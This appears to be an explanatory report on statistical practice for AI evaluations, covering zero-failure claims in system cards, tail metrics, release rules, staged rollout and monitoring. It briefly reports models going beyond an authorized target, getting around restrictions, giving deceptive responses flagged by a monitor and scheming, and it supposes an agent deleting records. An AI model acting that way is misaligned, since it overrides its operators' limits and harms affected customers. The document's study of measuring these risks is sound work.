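In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore, published a best-practice document that builds on NIST's draft. It recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It accepts summary statistics for headline comparisons but says they are insufficient without full logs. It doesn't specify which worst-case statistic to use or cover how to interpret results. The civil rights groups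 had asked NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation uncovers harm, which is what a release rule specifies.

### Zero failures in system cards

OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows why sample size matters. It describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. The announcement doesn't give the number of runs or an upper bound on the true rate alongside this comparison.

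A blog post from the company noze, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives more exact figures from the system card, 48.2 and 0.0 percent. On a second test, about getting around restrictions, the figures are 0.29 percent for Sol and 0.00 percent for Astra.

If these rates are simple shares of runs, their decimals imply a minimum sample of 56 runs for 48.2 percent and 339 for 0.29 percent. With 56 clean runs on the first test, Astra's rate could be as high as 5 percent, but the improvement on Sol would be obvious. With 339 clean runs on the second, Astra's rate could be as high as 0.9 percent, three times Sol's, and a model no better than Sol would have a 37 percent chance of showing no failures. With 10,000 clean runs on that test, the upper bound on Astra's rate would be 0.03 percent, about a tenth of Sol's. Readers need the sample size to know which of these cases applies.

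Reichherzer and colleagues cite Astra's 0.0 percent alongside two results that do have sample sizes. According to the card for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, a monitor flagged 0.17 percent of responses to 100,000 prompts as deceptive, for an interval of about 0.15 to 0.20 percent. A study of scheming found no cases of one kind of misbehavior in 2,800 runs of a version of o4-mini, so the upper bound on the rate is 0.11 percent.

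Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. That is correct, but with an upper bound, readers would also know how much risk could remain. The bound would help with later models too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, repeats the authorized-target test. No later model can improve on a score of zero, but the upper bound can still fall if OpenAI does more runs.

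*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results and found that, for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature or the prompt format. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the developers had provided none of these details and the outside evaluators had provided 16.6 percent.

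### A model report

Suppose a retailer wants to release a customer-service agent that will handle 400,000 requests a month. The table shows what the agent's evaluation report might contain, with invented numbers.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 requests, a random sample of those customers sent in October, excluding requests with attachments |
| Runs | 20 per request, each on a fresh copy of the database |
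| Mean success rate | 91.7% (95% interval: 90.5% to 92.9%) |
| 5th percentile of per-item success rates | 50% (35% to 60%) |
| Mean of the worst 5% of items | 21% (12% to 30%) |
| Minor failures: the customer has to ask again | 1,412 runs |
| Moderate failures: wrong item or amount, which staff can correct | 236 runs |
| Serious failures: a refund goes to the wrong customer | 12 runs, on 3 requests |
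| Critical failures: the agent permanently deletes a customer's records | None (upper bound: 0.3%) |
| Check on the grader | People read 300 runs that passed and found no missed failures, so up to 1% of passes could be wrong |
| Transcripts | All 12 serious failures, and one run of each request that failed every time |

The upper bound for critical failures is easy to get wrong because repeated runs do not replace new requests. The retailer saw no deletions in 20,000 runs across 1,000 requests. If deletions depend entirely on the request, only the 1,000 requests count, and the bound is 0.3 percent. Treating all 20,000 runs as independent would lower it to 0.015 percent. The retailer doesn't know how deletions would arise, so it should report the higher figure. At 400,000 requests a month, that bound allows 1,200 deletions, so the evaluation is far too small to support a decision about this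 harm.

Similarly, the 12 serious failures came from only three requests, so they provide about as much information as three independent failures. The estimated rate is 0.06 percent, but a true rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.18 percent is plausible.

A fixed rule for choosing transcripts prevents the developer from publishing only its milder failures. The retailer should also remove customers' personal details from the transcripts before publishing them.

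The report should include the full distribution of per-item results as well, because another reader may need a different quantile:

| Observed success rate | Share of requests that reach it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 62.0% |
| At least 95% | 77.0% |
| At least 80% | 89.0% |
| At least 55% | 95.0% |
| At least 5% | 98.5% |

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, call this kind of summary a performance profile. It plots the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommended these profiles. Papers in the field often compared algorithms on dozens of video games with only a handful of runs per game, so a few lucky runs could change the ranking. The profiles show the whole distribution, with a confidence band from resampling the runs within each game.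 An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about new requests should resample the requests too.

For a single headline score, the same paper recommended the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This mean gives a stable comparison of algorithms, but it would be a poor basis for a release decision because it leaves out the worst failures.

### The case for one headline number

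A buyer comparing ten models wants one number for each, but the retailer's report has at least eight. The mean is usually best for ranking because it is the most precise. Its interval in the report is 2.4 points wide, compared with 18 points for the mean of the worst 5 percent.

Tail results are more useful for deciding which models to rank than for ranking them. A buyer can first rule out any model whose serious failures exceed a limit, then rank the rest by a single number, the mean.

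If one model's performance profile is never below another's, that model does at least as well on the mean, every quantile and every tail mean, so the choice of summary makes no difference. If the profiles cross, different summaries can favor different models, and the buyer needs to decide which failures matter most.

A report can also link a headline number to its evidence. In Reuel and colleagues' system, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" can trace the score to accuracy on the advanced part of one benchmark, MATH-500. The links stop at the metric, so an evaluator who wants readers to see the tail would have to add a link to the per-item results.

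### Gaming a tail score

NFHA warns that evaluation frameworks often become targets for developers to optimize. Averages have this problem too, but a tail score depends on fewer items, so it is easier to manipulate.

In the retailer's test, the worst 5 percent is 50 requests. If the developer trained the agent on exactly those 50 until it always succeeded, the mean would rise from 91.7 to 95.7 percent. The mean of the worst 5 percent, now a new set of requests, would rise from 21 to 66 percent. Customers might notice no difference, because their requests would not be the ones the agent was trained on.

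To keep developers from fitting an agent to the test requests, evaluators can draw new requests from the same population for each evaluation and keep them private until the developer has submitted a final version. If the tail score falls sharply on new requests while the mean hardly changes, the developer has probably fitted the agent to the old ones.

A developer can also improve the tail by having the agent avoid hard requests. Suppose the retailer's agent sent staff every request with a success rate below 80 percent, and the evaluator left those requests out of the score. The 5th percentile would rise from 50 to at least 80 percent. This could be a sensible way to run the service, but staff would handle 11 percent of requests, or 44,000 a month. The report should therefore state how many requests the agent refused or sent to staff.

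Evaluators can also flatter a system by choosing a favorable summary from the many possible quantiles and tail means, so they should state which one they will report before they see any results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice to document and approve the planned tests and a draft of the report before work on the new model begins.

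### A release rule for one failure in 10,000

A release rule turns a tolerated rate into a pass-or-fail test. Suppose the retailer can accept 40 refunds to the wrong customer each month, because it can reimburse the people affected. At 400,000 requests a month, that is a rate of 1 in 10,000. The agent's estimated rate of 6 in 10,000 is too high, so the developer fixes the fault and the retailer tests the new version on new requests, running each request once.

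Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. This protects customers, but it also rejects many systems that meet the limit. If the new agent fails once in 20,000 requests, half the tolerated rate, it has only a 22 percent chance of passing. A longer test that allows a few failures gives such a system a better chance:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing at the tolerated rate | At half that rate | At a tenth of that rate |
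|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,500 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 105,200 | 5% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 194,500 | 5% | 82% | Over 99.9% |

Every test in the table protects customers equally well against a system whose failure rate is at the limit. The extra runs benefit the developer by making an acceptable system less likely to fail the test through bad luck. A developer who expects a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 can reasonably choose the test that allows two failures, which such a system passes 97 percent of the time. One who expects 1 in 20,000 needs about 195,000 runs and may find it cheaper to improve the agent first.

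The evaluator can stop as soon as the number of failures exceeds the allowance, because the system can no longer pass. But stopping early because the results look good would weaken the test.

The rule also has to define what counts as a failure. A grader with the 0.5 percent false alarm rate used earlier would flag about 150 acceptable runs in 30,000, and no system would pass, so people have to confirm each flag. If the grader catches only 80 percent of real failures, the clean test needs 37,500 runs instead of 30,000.

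### Retesting until a system passes

A developer whose system fails has reason to ask for another test, especially since the clean test rejects 78 percent of systems whose failure rate is half the tolerated rate. But repeating the test until the system passes defeats its purpose, as it does with Wilks's formula.

Making small changes between tests does not remove the problem. If a developer submits 20 versions, all exactly at the tolerated rate, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. The developer may then sincerely believe the last change fixed the fault.

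One solution is to make later tests harder. The retailer can allow a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly passing on the first attempt, 1.25 percent on the second, and half the previous chance on each later attempt. The total chance then never exceeds 5 percent, however many attempts there are. If no failures are allowed, the first three tests would need about 36,900, 43,800 and 50,800 runs. If the system will not change between attempts, the retailer can instead plan one longer test from the start that allows a few failures.

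A report on a successful test should list the earlier attempts. Otherwise a reader can't tell a system that passed on its first attempt from one that passed on its tenth.

### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

Testing for a rate of 1 in 10,000 is practical, but some harms must be much rarer. Two 1993 papers on safety-critical software, such as aircraft controls, argue that testing cannot demonstrate such low rates. The target for this software can be one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

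Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out the arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. By the rule of three, showing that software meets the aircraft target requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years.

Butler and Finelli also show that extrapolating from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix faults still takes too much testing. They consider having several teams write the program separately and using the majority output, too. This works only if the versions rarely fail together, which is just as hard to establish by testing. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

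Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They ask how confident an assessor should be about future use. If the assessor starts with almost no idea of the failure rate and then sees a system run for a thousand hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another thousand is only about even. The equivalent formula for separate runs, if every failure rate was equally likely at the start, is

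chance that the next *m* runs are clean = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

where *n* is the number of clean runs so far. After 30,000 clean runs, a service with a million requests a day would have about a 3 percent chance of getting through its first day without a failure.

An assessor who starts with more confidence in the system will reach a more favorable conclusion, but that confidence has to come from evidence other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini consider several kinds, including a careful development process and experience with similar products. They find no convincing way to use such evidence to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion.

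AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run many tests at once. At one cent per run, 3 billion runs would cost $30 million, which a large developer could afford. For agent tasks that cost a dollar each, the total would be $3 billion, and the developer would have to repeat the runs after retraining the model.

The test would also have to match real use extremely closely. Suppose one request in 100 million is of a kind that always causes a catastrophe. The failure rate is then ten times the target of one in a billion, but a test that leaves out that kind of request will never reveal the problem. Importance sampling and extrapolation reduce the number of runs needed, but they can miss the problem too.

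### Limits on severity

Littlewood and Strigini's argument is a reason to design a service so that its safety does not depend on the AI system being almost perfect. One way is to cap the possible loss, as the spending limit on an agent's payment card does. If the retailer keeps deleted records for 30 days, its agent cannot destroy them permanently. A wrongful deletion is then a moderate failure instead of a critical one, so the retailer can tolerate a higher rate of them.

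The retailer could also add a separate check on the agent's actions. Suppose the agent tries to send a refund to the wrong customer at most once in 10,000 requests, and the check misses at most 1 in 100 such mistakes. Then at most one in a million requests leads to a wrong refund. The retailer could support this bound with 30,000 clean runs of the agent and about 300 deliberate mistakes, all of which the check catches. Testing the agent and the check together would take 3 million clean runs. Testing them separately gives at least 90 percent confidence instead of 95, because either bound could be wrong.

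The calculation fails if the deliberate mistakes are easier to catch than the agent's own. If the check misses half of the agent's real mistakes, the rate is one in 20,000. The retailer should include real failures from earlier versions and use a check that doesn't rely on the same model or information as the agent.

### Staged rollout and monitoring

A staged rollout gives the system a small share of traffic first and increases that share as evidence accumulates. Suppose a service that will eventually handle a million requests a day has completed 30,000 test runs without a failure, and its operator waits for 30 failure-free days before each increase.

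| Share of traffic | Requests a day | Clean runs so far | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 330,000 | 1 in 110,000 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 1 million | 3.33 million | 1 in 1.1 million | 0.9 |

Traffic grows a hundredfold, but the number of failures consistent with the evidence stays at about one a day. The bounds assume that monitoring catches every failure and that the first users make the same kinds of requests as later ones. The second assumption may be false if the operator starts with volunteers or employees.

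The operator should also expect to find failures during the rollout. By the formula above, 30,000 clean runs give only a 9 percent chance that the 300,000 requests of the first stage will also be clean. A staged rollout keeps the damage small while the operator finds and fixes these failures, but it is unsuitable for a harm that must not happen even once.

The operator should decide beforehand how to respond to a failure, such as by returning to the previous stage or stopping completely. Without such a plan, the operator may give in to pressure to keep a popular product running.

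OpenAI used several of these measures for GPT-6 Astra. Before the launch, it announced that only a group of testers could at first use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and that it had added monitoring that could stop potentially unauthorized activity. It then released the model to a limited set of organizations and planned to give all paying ChatGPT users access over the following days. A few days of limited access can reveal common failures, but they provide little evidence about rare ones unless the volume of use is very large.

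Monitoring has to continue after the full release because users and their requests change. In a March 2026 report, NIST described a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings, even though evaluations before deployment are valuable. The Princeton researchers also recommend an incident reporting system modeled on aviation's, so that developers can learn from each other's failures.

Monitoring can become unreliable when its grader changes. NFHA found this risk in its own evaluation of housing recommendations, which depended on a language model that its provider could withdraw. An operator can prepare by saving a set of responses and scoring them with both the old and new graders before the switch. If the new grader flags twice as many of them, a doubling of the reported failure rate the following week doesn't mean the system has become less safe.
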